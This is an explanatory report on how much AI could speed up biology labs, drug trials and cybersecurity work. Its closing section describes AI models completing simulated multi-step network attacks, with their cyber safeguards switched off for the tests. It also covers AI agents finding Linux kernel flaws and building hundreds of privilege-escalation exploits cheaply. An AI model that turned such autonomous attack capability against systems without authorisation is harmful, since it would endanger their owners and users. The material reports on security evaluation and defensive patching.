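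Much work in molecular biology starts with cloning: copying a piece of DNA, inserting it into a DNA loop and putting the loop into living cells. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, that each step takes between several hours and a day, and the whole process up to a week. Samples may spend part of that week waiting for people. If a step finishes at 7 p.m. on Friday and nobody arrives until 9 a.m. on Monday, the sample waits 62 hours for a step that a robot could have started at once.

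Growth is harder to speed up, and how much of the wait can be avoided depends on the research question. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells about once a day. Twenty doublings turn one cell into roughly a million, which takes the bacteria under seven hours and human cells nearly three weeks. A biologist who only needs copies of some DNA could switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, and have a million cells in just over three hours. A biologist who studies human cells can't switch to a bacterium, and one who studies Alzheimer's disease faces a process that takes decades.

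Prices limit how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. McCarty reports that making one letter of DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and about 10 cents in late 2024, but that the price stopped falling around 2020. The gene for a protein of 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 letters, so at that price each new design costs about $300 before testing. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* attributes this partly to high profit margins and strong patents, which give suppliers less reason to cut prices than electronics makers have. Money can also shorten queues for instruments, except for those as rare as particle accelerators.

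Failed runs can waste more time than any single step in an experiment. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and disrupting a reaction. Codon's *AI for Science*, a newsletter essay from January 2023, describes two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, that took a year to discover why the same protocol gave them different results. Until somebody finds the cause, running such an experiment faster only produces more failures.

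### Prediction from existing data

AI can make some experiments unnecessary by predicting their results. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can easily determine the sequence of amino acids, but measuring the shape can take months or years, for example when they have to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence, and in July 2022 the company released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

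AlphaFold was possible because structural biologists had been putting the protein shapes they measured into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. Each entry pairs a known chain with its measured shape in a standard format. AlphaFold's developers could train a model on these pairs and test it on shapes it had not seen. Reinhardt points out in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* that most AI for science follows the same pattern, in which people carefully collect a clean dataset and train a specialised model on it.

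Drug designers need to know how proteins interact with other molecules, and a predicted structure may not show this. Codon noted that the 2022 structures did no better than chance when researchers used them to model such interactions, for example with antibiotics. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but a molecule that binds to the right protein can still fail as a drug.

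Cell biology has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. According to McCarty, nobody can reliably predict, without trying it, whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, although *E. coli* is the most studied microbe. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, blames the instruments. The standard way to examine a white blood cell chasing bacteria is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once, which does not show how the cell keeps correcting its course. Plesa argues that a measurement can be fast, leave the cell alive or cover many molecules at once, but no existing tool does all three. Collecting more snapshots would not solve this, and better instruments take time to build.

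In materials science, databases describe many finished materials, but papers rarely describe failed attempts to make them, so a model may learn which materials should exist without learning how to produce them. Access to data is also a problem. The security organisation NTI warns in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* that private datasets may increasingly drive progress in biology, which would concentrate the most advanced capabilities in well-funded companies.

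AI can still make discoveries in existing data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's experts don't know what the system does. Finding out will probably take experiments.

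### Fewer and better experiments

Anandkumar, a computer scientist, wants AI to ease the backlog of untested ideas by simulating physical processes in enough detail to replace many experiments. One approach uses neural operators, models that learn how a physical system, such as a moving fluid, changes over time. This should work best where scientists already know the governing equations or have plenty of measurements. It will probably replace fewer experiments on cells. McCarty argues that researchers can't build an accurate "virtual cell" by computation alone and first need to learn more from real cells.

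AI can also help by choosing which experiment to run, but it was still poor at this in September 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records available when the laboratory faced a decision, and had to say what should happen next. Graders compared the answer with what the laboratory had decided, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria.

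The five agents together met 47 per cent of the criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21 per cent of those about choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first. In one task, a compound that kills cells also switched on a signalling pathway early and strongly, and the question was whether the pathway caused the deaths or only accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that could answer this question but ranked it second.

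Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave a one-sentence hint for each, pointing to evidence already in the records. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. So it had the necessary knowledge, and better training might well teach models to use it. But whoever wrote the hints knew the answer, which a scientist at the bench does not. The scores are also rough, because each agent tried each task only once and the laboratory's own decision may not have been the best one. All three researchers work for Gamow Labs, which sells data for training AI on such tasks.

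### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software proposes a batch of experiments, and a checking program rejects any the equipment can't do. Robots then mix the samples, keep them at the right temperature and measure the results. The software uses the measurements to plan the next batch.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the best-documented recent case. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Success was unusually easy to measure because the test protein glows green, so a machine can tell from the brightness how much of it a recipe has made.

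Over six rounds in six months, the robots tested about 29,500 recipes on 480 plates, each with 384 small wells. Smith and colleagues also give a larger total of 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier one, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

Waiting for reactions probably took up only a small part of the six months. A reaction usually took 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so six in a row would take about five days, though each round may have needed several batches. During the six months, staff also changed chemical stocks that the robots had trouble dispensing, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. The last three rounds took only two months, and a laboratory that automated more of the preparation could probably go faster.

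Ginkgo's staff also did much of the other work, including writing all the instructions for the robots, preparing and loading the materials, and repeating the best reactions by hand in larger tubes. Within these limits, GPT-5 made few serious mistakes, and only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws.

It is hard to say how much of the 40 per cent saving came from GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's protocol fixed the amounts of both in advance, at lower levels than that recipe used. The published figures imply that the cost of a litre of the mixture fell by about $390, of which only about $65 came from cheaper chemicals. GPT-5 contributed mainly by getting more protein out of the leaner mixture. But before the round with the big improvement, staff had improved the DNA and extract and given GPT-5 internet access and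 a paper on the earlier recipe.

Smith and colleagues also did not have a human expert or ordinary optimisation software direct the same robots, so there is no baseline for judging GPT-5's choices. According to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*, Ginkgo's chief executive has been planning a protein-design contest between a leading scientist and OpenAI's models. That contest might provide a baseline. It is also uncertain how useful the recipe is for proteins other than the test protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, a sensitive test detected nine, and six showed up on a standard gel. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work still needed experienced operators.

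Most laboratory instruments can't communicate with each other, and specialists typically spend weeks or months connecting them. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared specification that cuts this to hours or minutes for any device that software can control. AI agents can then run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms around the clock, and in some cases recover from equipment errors without help. Anthropic gave no figures for throughput or cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that the standard works with other companies' models, but that only a handful of companies had access when it came out in August 2026. In September, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* that the company had opened its own biology laboratory in San Francisco.

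Faster connections matter most to laboratories that often change their equipment or methods, and robots have served these laboratories badly. Codon reported in 2023 that academics made little use of cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions to robots over the internet, because messy and varied methods are hard to turn into reliable code. According to NTI, laboratory robots are still not widespread, and even advanced laboratories typically need a person to help. Laboratories can also save time by putting every stage in one place, as Shanghai's Zhangjiang science hub does with molecular design, synthesis, cell tests and animal studies.

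Headlines about automated discovery can overstate how new the results are. In January 2023 the company AbSci announced that it was the first to use generative AI to design and validate new therapeutic antibodies without any examples to start from. The next day Surge Biswas, co-founder of another biotechnology company, replied that AbSci had taken existing antibodies with known targets and redesigned only one of their six binding loops. A reader could accept the laboratory results and still dispute that the antibodies were new.

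AI has since become much better at protein design. In August 2026, investment researchers had Claude run more than 300 sub-agents overnight to design a set of proteins, which it then sent to a laboratory for testing (Citrini 2026, *Citrini Therapeutics*). In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by general-purpose models bind to five targets. However, binding is only an early step towards a drug.

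### Skill that papers leave out

A published recipe for carbon nanotubes might give a temperature of 800°C and a nickel catalyst. Reinhardt explains that to make it work, an experimenter also has to know that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature, that residue from the last run affects the yield, and that the catalyst particles must be the right size. When a run fails, the experimenter may work out why from how the sample looks or how the equipment sounds. An AI system could read every paper on nanotubes without learning any of this.

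AI tests can have the same blind spot. OpenAI notes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that benchmarks based on charts and images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. In November 2026 it introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data instead.

To record the missing knowledge, Reinhardt proposes laboratories that do serious research while body cameras, computers and instruments log everything, including the failures. The laboratories would train AI on the records. The programme would cost $2 billion over eight years and start with 20 pilot laboratories. Because the data could also help people with harmful aims, he would exclude the most dangerous research and vet users.

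Video and instrument logs would probably capture part of this skill. A camera could have recorded the oily residue from Rodriques's gasket, but a person or an AI system would still have had to recognise that it mattered. Touch is harder to record. *Beyond the Desk* describes a nuclear scientist who handles delicate fuel capsules partly by feel, which a video can't show, though force sensors might record some of it.

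The 12 scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* also had reasons to avoid AI that would remain even with more data. A neuroscientist who implants sensors in a rodent's brain can't risk a wrong suggestion during surgery, and a chatbot is awkward to use in a clean room or at a remote volcano. Most of the scientists wanted AI to monitor experiments, organise the laboratory's knowledge or do chores, while they did the science themselves. These are the preferences of a small group, so they are better evidence of how soon scientists will adopt AI than of what it could learn to do.

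Instrument records may have helped GPT-5 in the Ginkgo project. From the fourth round, it received details such as batch numbers, dispensing errors and the actual length of each incubation, and its results improved sharply. But the project also made other changes before that round, so nobody can tell how much the records helped.

Automation also makes some skills unnecessary. A lab with a well-calibrated robot doesn't need scientists with steady hands to move small volumes of liquid. Codon reports that when twenty scientists each try to move 10 microlitres, they are off by about 5.7 per cent.

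### How much faster could biology go?

The tenfold speed-up Amodei describes would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. McCarty finds this vision inspiring but doubts that even such powerful AI could reach its full potential in biology unless laboratories first collect better data. In Anthropic's economic model, the gain for chemistry is 3 to 4 times if AI does all non-physical work.

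People who build self-driving laboratories are more optimistic than that model. Smith and colleagues expect these laboratories to replace more and more traditional bench work within a few years. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, says AI has already fundamentally changed how she practises science (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). Both have a commercial interest, and one successful project with an easily measured result doesn't show that the approach would work across biology.

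The speed-up may vary too much between tasks for a single number to describe it. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (November 2026) considers a scenario in which AI gains no fundamentally new abilities but continues to get faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable. TsviBT expects some tasks to speed up 10 or 100 times, and others, such as designing novel experiments or reaching a new conceptual understanding, to speed up only a bit. The LabBench results support this division, since no agent met more than 9 per cent of the criteria for experiment design. However, the effect of the hints suggests that experiment design could move to the faster group without a fundamentally new kind of AI.

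The tenfold figure is plausible for some kinds of laboratory work and hard to believe for others, depending mainly on how long each experiment takes.

### Fast cycles and slow ones

An experimental cycle runs from preparing an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one. The table ranks laboratory work by typical cycle length. The times are illustrative round numbers, and real projects vary widely, especially in chemistry and materials science. The last column is based on a hypothetical case in which scientists used to spend a week thinking between experiments and AI cuts this to almost nothing.

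| Type of work | One cycle | Cost of a cycle | What robots can't shorten | Speed-up of a chain of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-free biochemistry | 1 day | About 3 cents of ingredients per reaction | The reaction | 8 times |
| Chemistry and materials | 3 days | Low for simple mixtures, high for scarce instruments | Heating, cooling and slow reactions | 3.3 times |
| Bacteria | 1 week | Hundreds of dollars if it needs a new gene | Growth, though faster species exist | 2 times |
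| Human cells | 3 weeks | Higher, because cells need weeks of care | About one division a day | 1.3 times |
| Crops and long animal studies | 1 year | High | Seasons and development | 1.02 times |
| Ageing and slow diseases | Several years or more | Very high | The process itself | Almost none |

Cell-free biochemistry costs a few cents a reaction at the prices Smith and colleagues used, excluding plates, robots and staff. A laboratory can therefore test thousands of recipes without having to choose each one well. Choosing well matters more for a year-long animal study, because faster thinking barely shortens the study but picking the right one first could save a year. Agents in LabBench lacked this skill at choosing experiments.

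The table's order cuts across the usual boundaries between fields. A biochemist who works without living cells could soon move almost as fast as someone testing small AI models, while a colleague in the same department who studies ageing in mice would gain little. Researchers in slow fields may gain most by answering the same question with a faster method from higher in the table, as in Amodei's example of using cells in a dish instead of live animals. That saves time only if the results still hold in a whole body, and for a new drug the final check is a trial in patients.

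## How much do trials and regulation slow medicine?

Human trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug, and faster thinking does little to shorten them. The median time from the first human volunteer to approval reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA sells data to drug companies and runs trials for them.

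### From target to approval

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body involved in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it and choose a candidate. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Researchers then run preclinical tests in cells and animals to check whether the candidate is safe enough to give to people.

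The table's figures for the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Main question | People | Time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
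| Phase 3 | Does it beat the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Even the longest of these times add up to only about seven years. Gaps between trials, extra trials within a phase and the final review account for much of the rest of the ten years.

Estimates of how often drugs succeed in trials vary. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, gives a Phase 3 success rate of 57.8 per cent, about twice the FDA's figure. If Teslo's figure is right, 13 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases; if the FDA's is right, 6 per cent do. Most compounds fail before Phase 1, and only about one in 250 that enter preclinical testing succeeds, according to IntuitionLabs' *The Drug Development Timeline* (2025). These failures account for much of the cost of a new drug, which Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring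 in the clinic?*, puts at up to $2.6 billion.

Suppose that finding a candidate takes four years, preclinical tests take one and clinical development takes ten, for a total of 15. If AI could find the candidate instantly, 11 years would remain, a cut of 27 per cent. If preclinical tests also took no time, the drug would still need ten years, so it would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. Halving clinical development would save the same five years without any help from AI in discovery. The 15-year total is realistic, since Drug Store News reports that drugs launched in 2024 had taken a median of 14 years from the first patent filing.

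A long delay does not by itself limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates from 2027 on, ten times as many drugs could reach patients each year from about 2037. But companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, and testing enough candidates for 790 a year would take far more volunteers, hospitals and money. Most drugs that will launch in the next few years are already in trials. Based on those drugs and past success rates, IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) projects 70 to 80 launches a year over the next five years.

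### Why trials take so long

Some outcomes take years to appear. A company that wants to sell a new drug for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, has to show that the drug reduces fractures. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so Phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to Teslo. For a drug against ageing, researchers might have to follow people for decades.

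This wait can be shortened by using a surrogate endpoint, which is an early measurement, such as bone density, that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. AI could help find such measurements, but regulators have to accept them, and the effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo thinks the science was ready and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process.

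Slow outcomes also affect which diseases companies work on. The FDA accepts short-term surrogate outcomes in about 92 per cent of its approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment. If AI makes drug candidates plentiful, research on diseases with quick, clear outcomes will probably benefit first, and research on ageing last.

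Recruitment can take longer than treatment. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a lung disease, entered Phase 3 in September 2026. Each of about 320 patients will receive a year of treatment, but the trial registry lists the main results for October 2029, so about two of the three years will go mostly to recruitment. Generate Biomedicines is testing an asthma antibody in two trials of 786 people each. It treated the first patient in January 2026 and expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028.

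Recruitment is also getting slower. Across the industry, enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Gaps between trials grew by three months, partly because companies were slow to decide what to do next. AI could help by searching hospital records for suitable patients, choosing trial sites and preparing the next trial before the last one ends. It can't supply more patients with a rare disease or more nurses at an overstretched hospital. If AI leads to many more drug candidates, their trials will compete for the same patients.

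Regulatory review usually takes less time than either of these. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib succeeded in two Phase 3 trials in December 2025. Takeda then spent nine months analysing the results and preparing and filing its application. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA accepted the application in September 2026 and plans to decide in mid-March 2027, a priority review of about six months. AI could shorten much of the paperwork.

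Reform could also speed up the start of trials. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a typical Phase 1 trial before it begins. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified, though it can still stop an unsafe study. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients the drug in about half the time, but this figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

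Regulators also influence the other delays, because they decide which outcomes count and how many patients a company has to study. Reviewing applications faster would by itself save only months, while accepting a reliable early measurement instead of waiting for fractures could save years.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1, but it is less clear that they have any advantage in Phase 2.

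| Source of the estimate | AI drugs, Phase 1 | Comparison | AI drugs, Phase 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQVIA Institute | 75% | Substantially lower | On a par with others | Similar small companies |
| Boston Consulting Group | 80 to 90% | About 50% | About 40% | About 40% |
| PitchBook | 80 to 90% | 40 to 65% | About 40% | 29% |

The first row comes from *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), the second from an analysis of about two dozen molecules that ProMarket describes, and the third from BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The last two give similar Phase 2 success rates for AI drugs but different rates for ordinary drugs. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. If four out of ten trials succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere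 from 12 to 74 per cent. None of the three analyses has enough Phase 3 results to give a success rate for that phase.

A good record in Phase 1 and an ordinary one in Phase 2 would make sense. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on properties of the molecule, such as its toxicity and how long it stays in the body, and chemists have plenty of laboratory data on these. Success in Phase 2 also depends on whether the target matters in the disease. Roland notes that most AI programmes in IQVIA's sample design a molecule for an already known target, so in those programmes AI would not have improved the choice of target.

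If the Phase 1 success rate rose from 50 to 85 per cent, while Phase 2 stayed at 40 per cent and Phase 3 at 57.8 per cent, about 20 per cent of candidates would pass all three phases instead of 12 per cent. Companies would get 1.7 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates, but four out of five candidates would still fail, and the successful ones would take as long as before.

Rentosertib is the best evidence so far that AI can also find a new target. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, and to design rentosertib, which blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, reports that human testing began 30 months into the project.

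In a Phase 2a trial published in June 2025, 71 patients took Insilico's drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. But the groups were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a fall of 116.1 millilitres to a rise of 75.6, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and the investigators asked for longer and larger trials. Finding a candidate usually takes three to five years. Insilico saved between one and a half and three and a half years at that stage, but Phase 3 alone will take about three years.

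Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get past an early trial, Bilodeau reports.

Zasocitinib could become the first approved drug described as AI-discovered, though Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, disputes that description. The company used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified this one in 2020 for a target that was already known. Approval in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of what today's AI can discover.

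### Two ways to test medical AI

Developers can test a diagnostic system much faster than a drug if they use cases with known answers. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in October in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while physicians who could use reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

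Microsoft could test a new version of the system as soon as it was ready, because nobody had to wait for a patient to get better or worse. The study is good evidence that the system can reason its way to a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that patients would live longer if hospitals used it. Real patients may describe their symptoms badly or skip a test, and a correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment follows.

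A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening measured more outcomes that matter to patients, and took longer. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. An interim analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. The full results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), showed that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

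To work out these percentages, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening had missed, so they waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening can pick up slow tumours that would never have harmed the woman. A fall in interval cancers, however, would suggest that AI was catching dangerous cancers earlier. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even 106,000 women were too few to show whether AI reduced them, and an effect on deaths would take longer still to measure.

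By the time a long trial of an image-reading AI ends, the version it tested may be several generations old. Hospitals can reasonably use quick tests to check whether a new version reads images at least as well as the last, but they still need long trials to learn whether earlier detection saves lives.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. His forecast rests on the idea that major discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that they depend more on skill than on lengthy experiments. He also thinks many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years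 to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on each other, many teams of AIs could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei expects trials to speed up too, because he thinks much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show that it is worth taking. Regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months, and he argues that two months would have been enough. If a very effective drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could test many in parallel and improve on them several times within a decade.

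The standard formula for the size of a trial supports part of this argument. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

people, where p and q are the shares of each group who have the outcome. Suppose 3 per cent of patients on the existing treatment break a bone within three years. (This figure is invented.) A new drug that prevents 30 per cent of those fractures needs a trial of about 9,600 people, while one that prevents 90 per cent needs only about 700. Alternatively, the company could still enrol 9,600 people and see enough fractures in about 11 weeks instead of three years, provided the drug worked from the first day. A drug that rebuilds bone over a year would not.

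Safety testing is harder to speed up. About 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12 per cent on placebo. By the same formula, fewer than ten people per group would be enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda has results from nearly 3,000 patients. About 3,000 people have to take a drug for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000, and a more effective drug does not reduce that number. Side effects that take years to develop also need years of follow-up.

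Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. In osteoporosis, tests in rats predict a drug's effect in people so well that 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because the trials are so long and expensive. She also points out that AI learns mostly from data on cells and animals, and would need much more data from early human trials to predict reliably what works in people. The speed of those trials therefore limits how fast its predictions can improve.

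Osteoporosis is strong evidence that reliable drugs can still need slow trials. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because his argument depends on how well a drug works, and a drug that is almost certain to work can still prevent only a modest share of fractures. The Covid vaccines are not typical either. They worked very well, but infections were also common enough for researchers to compare the trial groups quickly, and governments treated approval as an emergency.

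Zasocitinib is a more typical test of Amodei's view. Its effect is large, doctors can see it after 16 weeks, and its target was already known. It will still have taken about seven years to get from identifying the compound to the FDA's decision. That is half the usual time but much longer than one year, and a decade has room for only one such round of development. Amodei's forecast for discoveries could come true while most of the resulting treatments arrived well after his ten years.

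Several observations would help decide between the two views. If Amodei is right, drugs with very large effects should start going from first volunteer to approval in a year or two, even without an emergency. AI-discovered drugs should also begin to succeed in Phase 2 clearly more often than other drugs, which would suggest that AI had become better at predicting human biology. If Teslo is right, even excellent drugs will still have to wait for patients, safety data and slow outcomes unless regulators change the rules. Recruitment times at companies that use AI heavily would show how much of that wait AI can remove. A new surrogate endpoint for a slow disease would shorten the wait further if regulators accepted it in two or three years instead of 12.

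The industry's median development time will be one of the last figures to change. A drug that completed ten years of clinical development in 2025 entered its first trial in about 2015, long before today's AI existed.

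## What does fast software research mean for cybersecurity?

Attackers and defenders both look for software flaws that let somebody do what the owner never intended. A developer who finds one can write a patch, an update that removes it, while a criminal can build an exploit, a working way to use it. Speeding up this research could therefore reduce the danger or increase it. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that attackers will be able to use newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale than before.

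### Why flaws are quick to find

Searching for software flaws involves almost none of the waiting that slows medicine. Researchers can copy a program in seconds and check a suspected flaw by running a test attack on their copy. If the test machine crashes, they reset it and try again. They rarely need a permit for this, although testing somebody else's live system without permission is a crime in most countries.

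A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, much as a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but a failed search for flaws doesn't prove that a program is safe. This favours attackers, who need only one flaw, over defenders, who want to know that none remain.

Many AI systems can also search for flaws at once. *System Over Model*, from the security company AISLE, describes a scanner that uses a small, cheap model to examine each file of a program separately. Each file takes about 60 seconds, so a laptop scanning 100 files in parallel can finish a 1,000-file program in about ten minutes. The scan only produces suspected flaws, but software can test many of those too.

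In cybersecurity, even the laboratory is software, so AI can help build it. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes a project in which the security firm Trail of Bits used AI to set up a testing lab in less than a day. The firm estimated that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. AI also used decades of public records of past flaws to look for similar mistakes in other programs. Few laboratory sciences have such a complete record of failures. The firm's engineers still confirmed the strongest findings by hand.

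### What the strongest models can do

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, found that in 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to somebody with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they had started to complete tasks that typically need ten or more years of experience.

The AI Security Institute also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute reports that a later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

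The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. This result suggests a true success rate above about 74 per cent on this network, but other networks could be harder. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and nobody was defending the network. A real security team on duty might have time to notice an intruder within five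 hours.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

The clearest figures on cost come from a search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers. OpenAI built a system of AI agents that looked for flaws, tested them, worked out which ones an attacker could use and drafted patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) reports that in one run the system confirmed 948 flaws an attacker could use and drafted patches for them, and that using the model cost $1.2 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026)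 cites an Axios report that the system identified 1,724 flaws in total, and that human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to Linux's maintainers.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cost of $1,280 per exploit, close to the roughly $1,270 found by dividing $1.2 million by 948. A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If that share applies to the 948, dividing the full $1.2 million among the others gives about $1,900 each, which is still probably less than a week's pay for an experienced security engineer.

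All 948 exploits are for "local privilege escalation", meaning that an attacker who already has limited access to a machine can take full control of it. They don't let an attacker break in from the internet, so they are dangerous mainly in combination with some other way in, such as a stolen password.

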